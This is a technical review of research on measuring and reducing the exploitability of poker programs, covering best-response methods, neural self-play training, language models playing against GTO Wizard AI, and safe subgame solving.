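Lisý and Bowling conclude that card abstraction causes considerably more exploitability than bet abstraction. This is true of Hyperborean, which had several bet sizes but grouped its hands. But Full Cards differs from it in both respects and has half the stack to lose, so comparing the two programs doesn't isolate the effect of either abstraction. It is safer to conclude that either one can add thousands of mbb/h of exploitability on its own. Removing the card groups takes so much memory that only a sparse set of bets will fit. Lisý and Bowling thought that a program close to equilibrium in full no-limit hold'em would require a "substantial paradigm shift".

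These losses are much larger than in limit hold'em, where programs with card abstractions typically had an exploitability of a few hundred mbb/h. The difference is probably due to bet size. When a no-limit program misvalues its hand, a perfect opponent can put 200 big blinds at stake, while in limit the betting stops after four small raises in a round.

The weaknesses of these programs come from situations that their stored strategies leave out or treat as identical to others. Search may help because a program that recomputes its strategy during play can include its exact cards and the opponent's exact bet in the game it solves.

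### How LBR can miss a weakness

Full Cards also illustrates the main danger of relying on LBR. Its exploitability within the four-action game is 90 mbb/h, but LBR's result there was −536. Exploitability is never below zero, so a negative LBR result gives no information about it. LBR also loses to DeepStack and to the neural network that Kubíček and colleagues trained without search, but those losses do not prove that either is close to equilibrium.

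The problem is easiest to see with a player who always calls. The best response is to call until all five public cards are on the table, then go all-in with any hand that is more likely than not to win. That happens on half the hands, and the all-in bet wins about three-quarters of the time. With 200 big blinds at stake, the average gain is

½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand

Lisý and Bowling ran LBR against this player and two others that ignore their cards. Results are in big blinds per hand, each equal to 1,000 mbb/h.

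| Player | LBR with fold, call; rounds 1–4 | LBR with fold, call; rounds 3–4 | LBR with FCPA; rounds 1–4 | LBR with FCPA; rounds 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 0 | 0 | 34.0 ± 0.5 | 49.0 ± 0.4 |
| Calls half the time, otherwise raises at random | 7.1 ± 0.5 | 16.2 ± 0.3 | 23.1 ± 0.5 | 24.4 ± 0.6 |
| Random legal action | 15.7 ± 0.4 | 2.2 ± 0.7 | 39.1 ± 0.6 | 80.7 ± 0.7 |

LBR finds between none and nearly all of the always-calling player's exploitability, depending on which actions it is allowed. If it can only fold or call, the two players have identical strategies and break even. If it can bet from the first round, it goes all-in as soon as its chance of winning is above a half, often with a hand that is only a slight favorite and may fall behind as more cards are dealt. If it has to wait until the turn to bet, it makes fewer such mistakes. When Lisý and Bowling let it bet only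 on the river, it won the full 50 big blinds.

LBR has the same fault against the competition programs. With 56 bet sizes, its winnings rise from 763 to 3,763 mbb/h against Slumbot and from 619 to 5,062 mbb/h against the 2013 Hyperborean when it can bet only in the last two rounds. Large early bets commit chips before LBR has much information about the opponent's hand, or make the opponent fold before the pot has grown. The unrestricted setting alone would suggest that Slumbot is about as exploitable as a player who always folds. LBR results are therefore hard to interpret without the list of allowed bets and rounds, and the highest figure from several settings is the most informative.

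### Learning a best response

LBR makes the same assumption about the rest of the hand against every program. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) replaced this assumption with estimates from a neural network that learns by playing against the program being tested. The network predicts how much the responder will win from each situation and which actions look promising. Other researchers call this method approximate best response (ABR).

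The method combines the network with a tree search. To choose an action, it repeatedly draws a possible hand for the program from the program's exact range, calculated by Bayes' rule as in LBR. For each hand, it simulates actions for both players until it reaches a new situation, then uses the network to estimate the value from there. The responses it tries most often in the simulations become the network's training targets. The result is still a lower bound on the program's exploitability, since the trained responder is only one possible opponent.

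Timbers and colleagues first tested ABR against players whose weaknesses were roughly known. Against a random player in Leduc hold'em, it won 98% of what an exact best response would. In no-limit hold'em, it won 49.7 big blinds per hand from a player that always calls, about the same as LBR's 49.0. Against a player that mixes calls with random raises, it won 47.9, nearly double LBR's best result of 24.4. LBR assumes that betting stops after its own action, which is badly wrong against this player, whereas ABR's network could learn otherwise.

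In *Approximate Exploitability*, the time the learner takes to exploit a strategy also gives a rough indication of how hard its weakness is to find, which exploitability does not measure. In Leduc hold'em, a strategy from seven iterations of CFR+ has nearly the same exploitability as always folding (1.01 versus 1). But the learner took longer to exploit the CFR+ strategy, because beating it requires a more complex response than letting the other player fold.

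Against Slumbot, ABR won 1,259 mbb/h using the FCPA actions in all rounds. LBR won 522 and 763 mbb/h in the tests where it could act from the beginning, and 4,020 when confined to the last two rounds. Timbers and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that LBR had depended on a restriction chosen by hand using knowledge of poker. ABR needs no such choice, but it has to train a new network for every program it tests, using about 130 specialized processors per run.

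The Slumbot that Timbers and colleagues used may also have differed from the original. Jackson supplied the 2016 data files, but they ran the files with newer code and a configuration that Jackson thought was the closest match to the original.

*OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for no-limit programs, takes a similar approach. In addition to using LBR, it trains a reinforcement learning agent against the program under test and measures how much that agent wins.

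Timbers and colleagues also applied their method to the board game Go, where they tested two versions of AlphaZero, a program that does use tree search, combined with a neural network. The weaker version won only 23% of games against the stronger one but was less exploitable. A trained responder beat it in about 20% of games and beat the stronger version in about 40%. The researchers raised the responder's success rate to around 90% by training it first against AlphaZero with a very short search and then lengthening the search in stages. Go has no hidden cards, so this experiment does not measure how exploitable a searching poker program is, but it shows that search and strong match results are not enough to make a program robust.

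### A depth-limited best response

Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, took a third approach, which needs no training against the particular program. Continual depth-limited best response (CDBR) builds a tree of the next few actions and fixes the program's known strategy inside it. At the edge of the tree, a value function estimates what each hand is worth if both players play optimally from there on. CDBR chooses the strategy that earns the most in this tree, acts, and then builds a new tree from the next situation, keeping its earlier choices fixed.

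LBR and CDBR both use the program's actual strategy for the near future and an assumption about play after that. LBR assumes that everyone will check or call, while CDBR assumes that everyone will play an equilibrium. Milec and colleagues proved that, with an exact value function, CDBR's assumption guarantees it at least the value of the game against any fixed strategy, so it cannot lose on average over both seats. LBR can lose on average, as its results against Full Cards show. In Leduc hold'em, Milec and colleagues found that LBR no longer made a profit against a strategy from 34 passes of CFR, although an exact best response could still exploit that strategy.

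The assumption also makes CDBR miss some weaknesses. It treats the program as making no mistakes beyond the edge of the tree, so it doesn't steer toward a bad one further on. Against a random player in Leduc, it won 74.4% of the best response's gain when looking one action ahead, 96% with three, and 97.1% with five. The best of all equilibrium strategies won only 32.6%, which shows how little an equilibrium may gain from a weak opponent. Looking further ahead doesn't always help, because CDBR may exploit an early mistake and so miss a larger one in a part of the game that it no longer reaches.

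For the no-limit test, Jackson gave Milec and colleagues the same Slumbot strategy that Timbers and colleagues had used. He confirmed that it differed from the one in the original LBR experiments, so Milec and colleagues reran LBR to test all three methods against the same opponent.

| Test | Slumbot strategy | LBR or other responder's actions | Winnings (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBR, Lisý and Bowling | Original 2016 | FCPA; rounds 3–4 | 4,020 ± 115 |
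| ABR, Timbers and colleagues | Later version | FCPA; all rounds | 1,259 (no margin given) |
| LBR, Milec and colleagues | Later version | FCPA; all rounds | 1,388 ± 150 |
| CDBR, Milec and colleagues | Later version | FCPA; all rounds | 1,774 ± 137 |

CDBR won the most against the later version, at 1,774 mbb/h. That version is therefore exploitable for at least this amount, which is more than twice the exploitability of a player who always folds. ABR did no better than LBR here, despite its training.

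The fall from 4,020 to 1,388 isn't clear evidence that Slumbot improved, because the two LBR tests used different settings. Lisý and Bowling never tested FCPA in all rounds against the original. Milec and colleagues found that making LBR wait until the last two rounds no longer helped against the later version. This suggests that the two strategies have different weaknesses, but it doesn't show how much their true exploitability differs. All three methods used only four actions against the later version, so the results don't measure how well it handles unusual bet sizes.

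CDBR's bound could probably be raised further. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) introduces a successor that also uses information about the opponent's play past the edge of the tree, by considering a set of possible continuations there. In poker and Battleship, it won more than twice as much from opponents whose mistakes came after that point.

### Slumbot as an opponent today

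Despite these weaknesses, researchers test new programs against Slumbot. It won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, and Jackson opened it to other programs online in 2021. Kubíček and colleagues describe it as the strongest available program that does not use subgame solving.

GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training software, has a program that computes its strategy during play. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that this program beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb/h over 150,000 hands in 2022. Provost and colleagues estimate that strong professionals win around 50 mbb/h, so this was a heavy defeat, but the margin was only about a ninth of what CDBR won from the later Slumbot strategy.

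Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake that help explain the gap. One is an action that loses money even against an equilibrium opponent, such as calling with a hopeless hand. The other is a reasonable action taken too often or too rarely, like playing rock too often in rock-paper-scissors, which loses nothing until the opponent adjusts. GTO Wizard's program does not adapt to its opponent, so its winnings come almost entirely from the first kind, while a best responder profits from both. The match provides little evidence of how exploitable either program is, and it cannot isolate the effect of search, because the programs also differ in how they were trained and what they store.

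## Neural networks that play without search

A neural network that replaces a strategy table can respond to any hand without first grouping it with other hands. The quality of the response depends on what the network learned from similar situations before the match.

### Learning average strategies and regrets

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) introduced neural fictitious self-play (NFSP). It builds on fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which each player repeatedly finds a best response to the opponent's average past behavior. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium. In NFSP, a best-response network learns how much each action earns, and an average-strategy network learns to imitate the best-response network's behavior so far.

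In Leduc hold'em, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06, on a scale where always folding loses the ante of 1. Heinrich and Silver's definition leaves it unclear whether this figure is exploitability or NashConv, which is twice as large. Common reinforcement learning methods diverged in the same game, as did NFSP when its average-strategy network learned only from recent choices. Heinrich and Silver then trained NFSP on limit hold'em without card abstraction, and it came close to the strength of the best programs that used abstraction. They evaluated that strategy through matches, so its exploitability is unknown.

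*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018) introduced Deep CFR, which uses neural networks to approximate CFR. The method was designed to avoid abstraction, partly because choosing a good abstraction requires knowing the equilibrium it is supposed to help find. Deep CFR plays sampled hands, calculates the regrets at the decisions it visits, and trains a network to predict the regrets everywhere else. Regret matching turns these predictions into a strategy for the next pass. As in ordinary CFR, only the average strategy approaches equilibrium, so Deep CFR trains another network to imitate that average.

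Deep CFR trains a network to imitate the average strategy, and this imitation adds errors. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) removes this step by keeping the regret network from every pass. The program plays the average strategy by picking one of the stored networks at random and following it. Steinberger found that this version was less exploitable than Deep CFR and beat it in direct matches.

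Both methods need a simulator that can return to a decision and try the other actions. *DREAM* (2020), by Steinberger, Adam Lerer and Noam Brown, removes this requirement by following a single line of play per hand, but this makes the results very noisy. Suppose the program samples an action a tenth of the time and the action earns 3 chips. To get the right average, it has to record 3 / 0.1 = 30 when it samples the action and 0 when it does not. DREAM reduces the noise with a learned baseline, which predicts what the action will earn. If the baseline is 2.5, the program records 2.5 when it does not sample the action and 2.5 + (3 − 2.5) / 0.1 = 7.5 when it does. The average is still 3, but the two values are 5 apart instead of 30. A version that samples in the same way without baselines performed poorly.

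### Policy gradients and the pull toward a reference strategy

A policy-gradient method trains the action probabilities directly. The network plays many hands against itself, and each update makes actions that earned more than expected more likely and those that earned less than expected less likely. A popular version, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how far the probabilities can move in one update.

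AlphaHoldem is a no-limit program from 2022 that Zhao and colleagues trained with PPO. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) describes its design. One part of the network processes the cards and another processes the betting, and the two join only just before the output. AlphaHoldem trains against a league of its own best past versions. A new version replaces the lowest-rated member of the league if its own rating is higher.

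Murgoci and colleagues list AlphaHoldem among programs with low exploitability and write that it plays as well as CFR-based programs after far less computation. But league ratings come from matches, and a program can beat all its predecessors while sharing a weakness with them. Kubíček and colleagues point out that PPO is not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium in self-play and may end with a highly exploitable strategy.

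One of the test games shows how players can move away from equilibrium while each tries to win more. Two players each choose a number between −1 and 1, x for player 1 and y for player 2, and player 1 wins x·y from player 2. In equilibrium both choose 0. If each player keeps adjusting their number to increase their own winnings, player 1 moves x by a small step times y, and player 2 moves y by the same step times −x. The pair (x, y) then spirals outward around (0, 0). With a step of 0.1, its distance from equilibrium grows by about 0.5% per update until it reaches the edge of the allowed range.

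A pull toward a fixed reference strategy stops the drift. With a pull of strength 0.2, the updates become

x ← x + 0.1 · [y − 0.2 · (x − x_ref)]

y ← y + 0.1 · [−x − 0.2 · (y − y_ref)]

If the reference is (1, 0), the players now spiral inward and settle at about (0.04, −0.19), which is a fifth as far from the equilibrium as the reference was. If that point becomes the new reference, the players settle five times closer again, and repeating the process brings them arbitrarily close to the equilibrium.

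Magnetic mirror descent (MMD), a method from 2023, applies the same idea to action probabilities. Researchers call the reference strategy a magnet. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, write the update as

πₜ₊₁ = argmax over π of [ E q(a) − α·KL(π, ρ) − (1/η)·KL(π, πₜ) ]

Here q(a) is the value of action a, E is the average over the actions that π takes, ρ is the magnet, and πₜ is the current strategy. KL measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. The term with α pulls the strategy toward the magnet, and the term with η keeps each update small.

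The update settles where π(a) is proportional to ρ(a)·exp(q(a)/α). Suppose the magnet gives raising and calling equal probability, and raising is worth 0.2 more. With α = 0.2 the player raises 73% of the time, while with α = 0.02 the player almost always raises. A larger α pulls the strategy harder toward the magnet, which keeps it mixed but makes the player choose worse actions some of the time. To approach a true equilibrium, the trainer has to move the magnet or gradually weaken the pull.

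Unlike NFSP and CFR, this training also doesn't need an average strategy, because the latest network plays. The theory only partly supports this practice. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method in self-play converges to an equilibrium of a game with such a pull. "Best-iterate" means that some of the strategies produced during training come close to the equilibrium, though the last one may not.

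### Exact exploitability in larger games

Most of these methods had exact exploitability results only from very small games, usually Leduc hold'em. The largest game that Rudolph and colleagues found in earlier work has 24,576 information sets. They argue that such games test the wrong skill, because in Leduc a network has to learn precise probabilities for a few situations it sees repeatedly, whereas in a large game it has to play well in situations it has never seen.

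They therefore wrote fast exact calculations for five games with 6 to 27 million information sets. One is a version of liar's dice. The other four are tic-tac-toe and a small version of the connection game Hex, each with two sets of rules. In both games, players cannot see each other's moves. In the "abrupt" version of each, a player who tries to move to an occupied cell loses the turn.

Rudolph and colleagues tested seven training methods with 50 random settings each, then retrained the best five settings from ten new random starts, for a total of 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each. MMD, PPO and a related policy-gradient method performed best, with about equal results. NFSP sometimes came close but usually did worse. ESCHER, a network version of CFR, was never competitive. PSRO, which trains a growing set of best responses and mixes among them, did badly except for occasional successes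 in the ordinary version of Hex. The first player can always win that game without randomizing, so it lacks the main difficulty of poker, which is the need to randomize well.

The table shows how large the remaining errors were in two of the games. A win scores 1 and a loss −1, so an exploitability of 0.14 means a perfect opponent would win 14 more games in a hundred than it lost. The MMD figures are approximate and come from a check against earlier work. The best tenth of PSRO's settings matched or beat the PSRO figures shown. Discounted CFR is a variant of CFR that stores its strategy in a table.

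| Game | Information sets | Discounted CFR, 512 passes | MMD network | PSRO networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.0004 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| Abrupt dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.0010 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The best kind of network was still hundreds of times more exploitable than the table. The comparison is uneven, because discounted CFR went through the whole game 512 times, while the network made only 10 million moves, fewer than the number of information sets in abrupt dark Hex. But it shows that a network can do well relative to other networks and still be quite exploitable, even in games far smaller than no-limit hold'em.

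The experiment also suggests that PPO may have seemed unsuitable for these games because earlier researchers ran it with too small an entropy bonus. Policy-gradient methods usually include this bonus, which rewards randomness and acts much like a magnet pulling the strategy toward uniform play. The best weights for the bonus were between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular libraries range from 0 to 0.01.

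Rudolph and colleagues consider the question open because they tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, four of their five games are similar, and preliminary runs suggested that all the methods would keep improving with more training. None of the five games is poker.

### MMPO: a network that learns its own bet sizes

In September 2026 Kubíček and colleagues applied training with a magnet to full no-limit hold'em, using a method they named Magnetic Mixture Policy Optimization (MMPO). Deep CFR and its successors choose from a fixed list of actions, so they need a list of bet sizes to play no-limit games. MMPO learns which sizes to use.

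At each decision, the network gives a probability to each of eight options: fold, check or call, all-in, and five kinds of bet. Each kind of bet has its own Gaussian distribution (bell curve) of sizes, with an average and spread measured as fractions of the pot. When the program picks a kind of bet, it draws a size from that curve and rounds it to the nearest legal bet. For example, if the curve has an average of 0.75 and a spread of 0.1, and the pot is 40 chips, the program will usually bet between 26 and 34 chips.

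A single curve is not enough, because a player may need to mix small bets with very large ones, and one curve centered between them would produce mostly medium bets. Kubíček and colleagues tested this in a game where the equilibrium is to choose −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. MMPO reliably found this mixture with three curves. Two should have been enough, but training could fail if both started on the same side.

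Training adjusts the probabilities of the eight options along with the average and spread of each curve. Both have a pull toward the magnet, which Kubíček and colleagues replaced with a more recent strategy every 20,000 updates. The pull has a strength of 0.2 for the probabilities but only 0.02 for the curves, because in early experiments a stronger pull kept the bet sizes from moving at all. The formula for KL helps explain this. For two curves with the same spread s and averages m and m_ref, it is

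KL = (m − m_ref)² / (2s²)

A narrow distribution of bet sizes is very hard to move. Moving the average bet by a tenth of the pot gives a KL of 0.02 if the spread is half the pot, but 2 if the spread is a twentieth of the pot, the smallest MMPO allows.

The network has four hidden layers of 1,024 units and was trained by self-play for four days on a single Nvidia H200 GPU. It uses no card abstraction and almost no knowledge of poker. The main exceptions are that it measures bets relative to the pot and that the five average bet sizes start between one-third and three times the pot.

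### How MMPO performed

Kubíček and colleagues calculated exact exploitability only in Kuhn poker, a three-card game. In that game and three other small games with several moves, MMPO got close to equilibrium with less training than NFSP or PSRO, although PSRO came closer when it had more time.

Kubíček and colleagues played the final network against the latest version of Slumbot for 900,000 hands of full no-limit hold'em. The network won by 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/h, a result too uncertain to distinguish from a draw. They also used information from Slumbot to compare the network's results with what Slumbot would have scored against itself with the same cards. The network did better by 28.2 mbb/h.

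A draw with Slumbot after four days of training on one GPU is impressive, since Jackson spent years developing Slumbot. But the match provides almost no evidence about exploitability. CDBR won 1,774 mbb/h from an earlier version of Slumbot, so a program can play at this level and still be highly exploitable.

Kubíček and colleagues report an LBR value of −1,622.7 ± 158.9 for the final network, but do not say whether this is LBR's winnings or the network's. In this test, LBR always checked or called in the first two rounds, and on the turn and river it chose among folding, calling, betting the pot and going all-in. Moravčík and colleagues report LBR's winnings, which were −383 ± 219 mbb/h against DeepStack with the same settings. If Kubíček and colleagues follow this convention, LBR lost heavily to their network, and the test found no weakness. But they caption the graph of their results during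 training as head-to-head performance against different methods, which could mean that the value is the network's own winnings. The network would then be exploitable for at least about 1,600 mbb/h, more than twice as much as a player who always folds. The value therefore cannot be used as evidence for either reading.

### Bets that the network stopped making

In Kubíček and colleagues' early training runs, later versions of the network kept beating older versions but did much worse against Slumbot. The cause was bets that the network had stopped exploring. In self-play, both players use the same network, so once it almost never makes a certain bet, it gets almost no training in responding to that bet or playing on after it. Its strategy in those situations still changes, because every update alters weights that all situations share. Slumbot still made some of these bets, and the network's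 responses to them had deteriorated.

Two changes are meant to keep rare actions in the training data. The network now chooses one of its eight options at random 1% of the time, and the training method corrects its estimates for these random choices. The training method also stops lowering the probability of an action that is very unlikely. Without this rule, the probability of some actions became so small that the network could not recover them when they turned out to be valuable.

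The bets and pot sizes from a million hands of self-play cover a wide range without gaps, and Kubíček and colleagues conclude that MMPO lacks the blind spots of abstraction bots. This is good evidence that the network encounters many bet sizes, but not that it responds well to each one. A perfect opponent would look for the sizes it handles worst. LBR used only pot-sized and all-in bets, and Slumbot bets only the sizes in its own simplified game, so neither opponent searched for those sizes. The early failure also shows that results against older versions of the same network can be misleading. Even after the changes, later versions of the final network kept improving against earlier ones but improved little against Slumbot.

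Kubíček and colleagues left out subgame solving to test the training method alone. The same three researchers add search to such networks in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026).

### Language models at the table

A general language model can also play poker without search. It isn't trained specifically for the game, but its training data includes a great deal of writing about poker strategy. In March 2026, Provost and colleagues tested several models against GTO Wizard AI, the program that had beaten Slumbot. GTO Wizard AI learned from hundreds of millions of hands of self-play and combines deep learning with an equilibrium-finding algorithm that runs during play. It is proprietary, so outside researchers cannot examine its strategy directly but can play against it through a public interface.

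Each model played 5,000 hands. It received the history of the hand as text, had no calculator or other tools, and had to explain each action. Because 5,000 hands would normally be far too few for a useful result, the benchmark uses AIVAT, which estimates how much of each result came from lucky cards or GTO Wizard AI's random choices and subtracts it. The corrections average zero, so they do not favor either player. They cut the standard deviation to about a third of its original value, so a match needs only about a tenth as many hands.

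In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) tested newer models in April and May 2026 and tried to improve their play with written rules. Their program uses ordinary code to classify the public cards, place the hand in one of 23 classes, and identify which of about 60 betting patterns has occurred. It then gives the model a short list of reasonable actions and only the advice that applies, written by experienced players.

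The list depends partly on each hand class's budgets for betting and calling. Earlier bets reduce these budgets in proportion to their size relative to the pot. A pair that uses the highest public card can typically bet in two rounds and call in three, while a middle pair can call only once or twice. This helps the model follow a consistent plan across rounds. The program never uses a solver during play, although the players who wrote the rules had studied solver strategies for years.

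The table gives results against GTO Wizard AI in mbb/h. The margins are one standard error, so a 95% interval is about twice as wide.

| Player | Without PokerSkill | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| GPT-5.3 | −160 ± 30 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| GPT-5.4 | −178 ± 37 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 86 | −80 ± 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 ± 45 | not tested |
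| GPT-4 | −1,362 ± 256 | not tested |
| PokerSkill rules, no language model | – | −132 ± 19 |
| Always folds | −646 ± 33 | – |

(Li and colleagues quote the Claude Opus 4.6 result without PokerSkill as well, but with a margin of 44. The player who always folds loses less than 750 mbb/h because GTO Wizard AI sometimes folds first.)

GPT-4 lost more than a player who folds every hand, while the best models from early 2026 lost about a quarter as much as that player. Some of the remaining losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 was wrong about its own hand around 2% of the time, usually about whether its two cards had the same suit. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 described its cards as a worthless king and queen when it had three fours.

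PokerSkill reduced the losses of all three models by about half or more. It is less clear how much the language models contributed, because the rules alone, always taking the first action on the list, did as well as GPT-5.5 without the rules. Adding GPT-5.5 to the rules improved the result by 75 mbb/h, about 2.7 standard errors. Adding Claude Opus 4.6 improved it by 52 mbb/h, or 1.5 standard errors, and the improvement from Claude Opus 4.7 was well within the margin of error.

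Li and colleagues also write that their agents outperform Slumbot, which lost 194 mbb/h to GTO Wizard AI. They acknowledge that the comparison is indirect. The agents did not play Slumbot, and losing less to a common opponent does not guarantee a win in a direct match.

### Value mistakes and frequency mistakes

GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponent. A match against it therefore reveals value mistakes, which lose money even to an equilibrium player, but not frequency mistakes, such as bluffing too rarely.

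Suppose there are 10 chips in the pot on the river and a player can either check or bet 10. The player is equally likely to have a hand that is sure to win or one that is sure to lose. In equilibrium the opponent calls half of all bets, so a bluff is as likely to win 10 chips as to lose 10. It earns nothing on average, the same as checking and losing. A player who never bluffs therefore does as well against this opponent as one who bluffs correctly. Either way, strong hands earn 10 chips when the opponent folds and 20 when the opponent calls, for an average of 15, and weak hands average 0.

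An opponent who notices that the player never bluffs will fold to every bet. The player's strong hands then win only 10 chips, and the player's average falls from 7.5 chips a hand to 5. Never bluffing is a frequency mistake, because it lowers the average by 2.5 chips against a perfect opponent but doesn't change it against an equilibrium player. Calling a bet of 10 with a hand that cannot win is a value mistake, because it loses 10 chips whether or not the opponent adapts.

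Some programs can learn to exploit opponents who choose certain actions too often or too rarely. Murgoci and colleagues extended the AlphaHoldem design with a network that reads the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. In Leduc hold'em, the extended program won about 1 big blind per hand from a group of deliberately flawed players, while a version trained like AlphaHoldem, without the record, won about 0.5.

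Language models probably make many frequency mistakes. Provost and colleagues observed that the models tend to choose the best action for the hand they hold without considering what other hands they would play the same way. When GPT-5.3 faces a raise in the big blind, it raises again only with its very best hands and calls with nearly all the others. An opponent who knows this can fold to the second raise unless they also have a strong hand. PokerSkill may help before the flop, where its tables specify how often to take each action. In later rounds it only narrows the choice, and the model chooses among the remaining actions.

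Provost and colleagues infer from the models' play that the models are likely to be highly exploitable. Apart from sampling error, a model's loss to GTO Wizard AI is a lower bound on its exploitability, which could be many times larger. Provost and colleagues also describe GTO Wizard AI as having close to zero exploitability, but they don't report a measurement.

Running LBR on a language model would be expensive. LBR requires knowing how the model would act with each of up to 1,326 possible hands, and GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill costs about $0.30 per hand played. Asking about every possible hand once would cost around $400 for each hand of the test, or $20 million for the 50,000 hands that Lisý and Bowling used. Each answer also gives only one action, not the probability of each action, so an accurate test would require asking every question many times.

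## Why solving part of a poker game can make play worse

Solving the rest of a poker hand during play can turn a perfect strategy into a highly exploitable one, even if the solution is exact. A program might do this because its stored strategy or trained network may handle a particular hand badly, and a few seconds of computation could produce a more detailed solution before it acts. Chess programs gain a great deal from this kind of search.

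A subgame is the part of the game that the program solves. In poker, it covers everything that can follow the bets and public cards so far, for every pair of private cards either player might hold. The program's existing strategy for the whole game is its blueprint, which can come from a table, an abstraction or a neural network.

### Options that no longer exist still matter

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a coin game to explain why the subgame alone does not determine the right strategy. One player, the owner, sees how a coin lands and can sell it or keep it. Selling earns the owner $0.50 if the coin landed heads and costs the owner $0.50 if it landed tails. If the owner keeps the coin, the other player guesses how it landed, and whoever loses the guess pays the other $1.

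If the guesser always says heads, the owner sells after heads and keeps the coin after tails, for an average of $0.75. If the guesser always says tails, the owner keeps the coin after heads and sells after tails, for an average of $0.25. The guesser's best strategy is to say heads a quarter of the time. Keeping the coin is then worth $0.50 after heads and −$0.50 after tails, the same as selling it, and the owner averages zero.

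If the two selling prices are swapped, the guesser should guess heads three-quarters of the time, even though the rules for guessing are the same and the owner can no longer sell once guessing begins. The prices still matter because they affect which coins the owner would keep. Similarly, how often a poker player should call a bet on the river depends partly on what the opponent could have won with each hand by playing differently on the flop.

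### A belief that the opponent can make false

The simplest way to fill in the missing information is to assume that both players have followed the blueprint so far. In this method, called unsafe solving, the program uses Bayes' rule to calculate a range for each player, then solves the subgame as if those ranges were correct. Its weakness is that the opponent can ignore the blueprint, and the program cannot tell from the bets and public cards whether they have.

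Kubicek and colleagues illustrate the danger with a biased version of matching pennies. Player 2 chooses heads or tails, and player 1 then chooses without seeing player 2's choice. Player 1 wins 1 if both chose heads, 2 if both chose tails, and nothing otherwise. If player 1 chooses heads with probability x, the average win is x when player 2 chose heads and 2(1 − x) when player 2 chose tails. The two averages are equal at x = 2/3, so choosing heads with that probability guarantees player 1 an average of 2/3. In equilibrium, player 2 also chooses heads two-thirds of the time.

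Suppose player 1 knows this equilibrium but re-solves the subgame before choosing, believing that player 2 chose heads with probability 2/3.

Heads: 2/3 × 1 = 2/3

Tails: 1/3 × 2 = 2/3

Every mixture of the two also averages 2/3, so the solver can return any of them, including always heads. If it returns always heads and player 2 knows this, player 2 will choose tails and player 1 will win nothing. Player 1's exploitability has then risen from 0 to 2/3, even though the blueprint and the subgame solution were both exact equilibria. A slightly different belief doesn't help, because if player 1 thinks heads is even a little more likely than 2/3, the only solution is always heads, and if a little less likely, always tails.

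*Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) uses rock-paper-scissors to prove that solving part of a game can make play worse even when the game has a single subgame and only one equilibrium. If the opponent is assumed to play each move a third of the time, always playing rock looks as good as any other strategy.

The error is smaller in poker, but more computation does not remove it. Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, started from an almost exact equilibrium of Leduc hold'em, discarded its strategy for the second betting round, and solved that round again. With unsafe solving, exploitability settled at about 0.080 chips per hand, on a scale where always folding loses 1. Neural networks have the same problem. According to *Safe Test-Time Reinforcement learning for Imperfect Information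 Games*, policy-gradient methods that approach an equilibrium when trained on the whole game can produce highly exploitable strategies when trained only on the current subgame.

### The resolving gadget

Burch and colleagues also found a way to solve a subgame without assuming anything about how the opponent got there. They add one decision for the opponent at the start of the subgame, a construction now known as the resolving gadget. It works as follows:

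1. Chance deals the opponent a hand. The probabilities depend on the cards and on the program's own earlier play, but not on the opponent's earlier choices.
2. The opponent looks at the hand and either stops or continues into the subgame.
3. An opponent who stops receives a fixed payoff, equal to what that hand would win by playing perfectly against the blueprint from this point on. This is the hand's counterfactual value against the blueprint.
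4. The program solves this enlarged game, plays its own part of the solution, and discards the opponent's part.

In an equilibrium of the gadget, each of the opponent's hands is worth exactly its fixed payoff. It cannot be worth less, because the opponent can always stop and take that payoff, and it need not be worth more, because the program can always go back to its blueprint. The opponent therefore cannot get more than the fixed payoff by continuing against the program's new strategy.

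This is enough to protect the program in the whole game. Let v(h, σ) be the most that the opponent can win with hand h from the start of the subgame against strategy σ. Let σ′ be a strategy that follows the blueprint σ before the subgame and the new solution inside it. Burch and colleagues proved that

if v(h, σ′) ≤ v(h, σ) for every hand h, then σ′ is no more exploitable than σ.

Working backward from the subgame shows why. At each earlier decision, a perfect opponent takes the most valuable action. If solving the subgame doesn't make any of the opponent's hands worth more on entering it, then no earlier action that leads there becomes worth more either, and the opponent's total cannot rise.

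Methods with this guarantee are called safe, but the guarantee has conditions. The game must have two players and be zero-sum, and neither player may forget what they have seen or done. The inequality has to hold for every hand the opponent could hold, including hands that the blueprint would never play this way. The fixed payoffs must also be correct and the solution exact. If they are only approximate, exploitability can rise by up to

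(n − 1)·ε_S + ε_R

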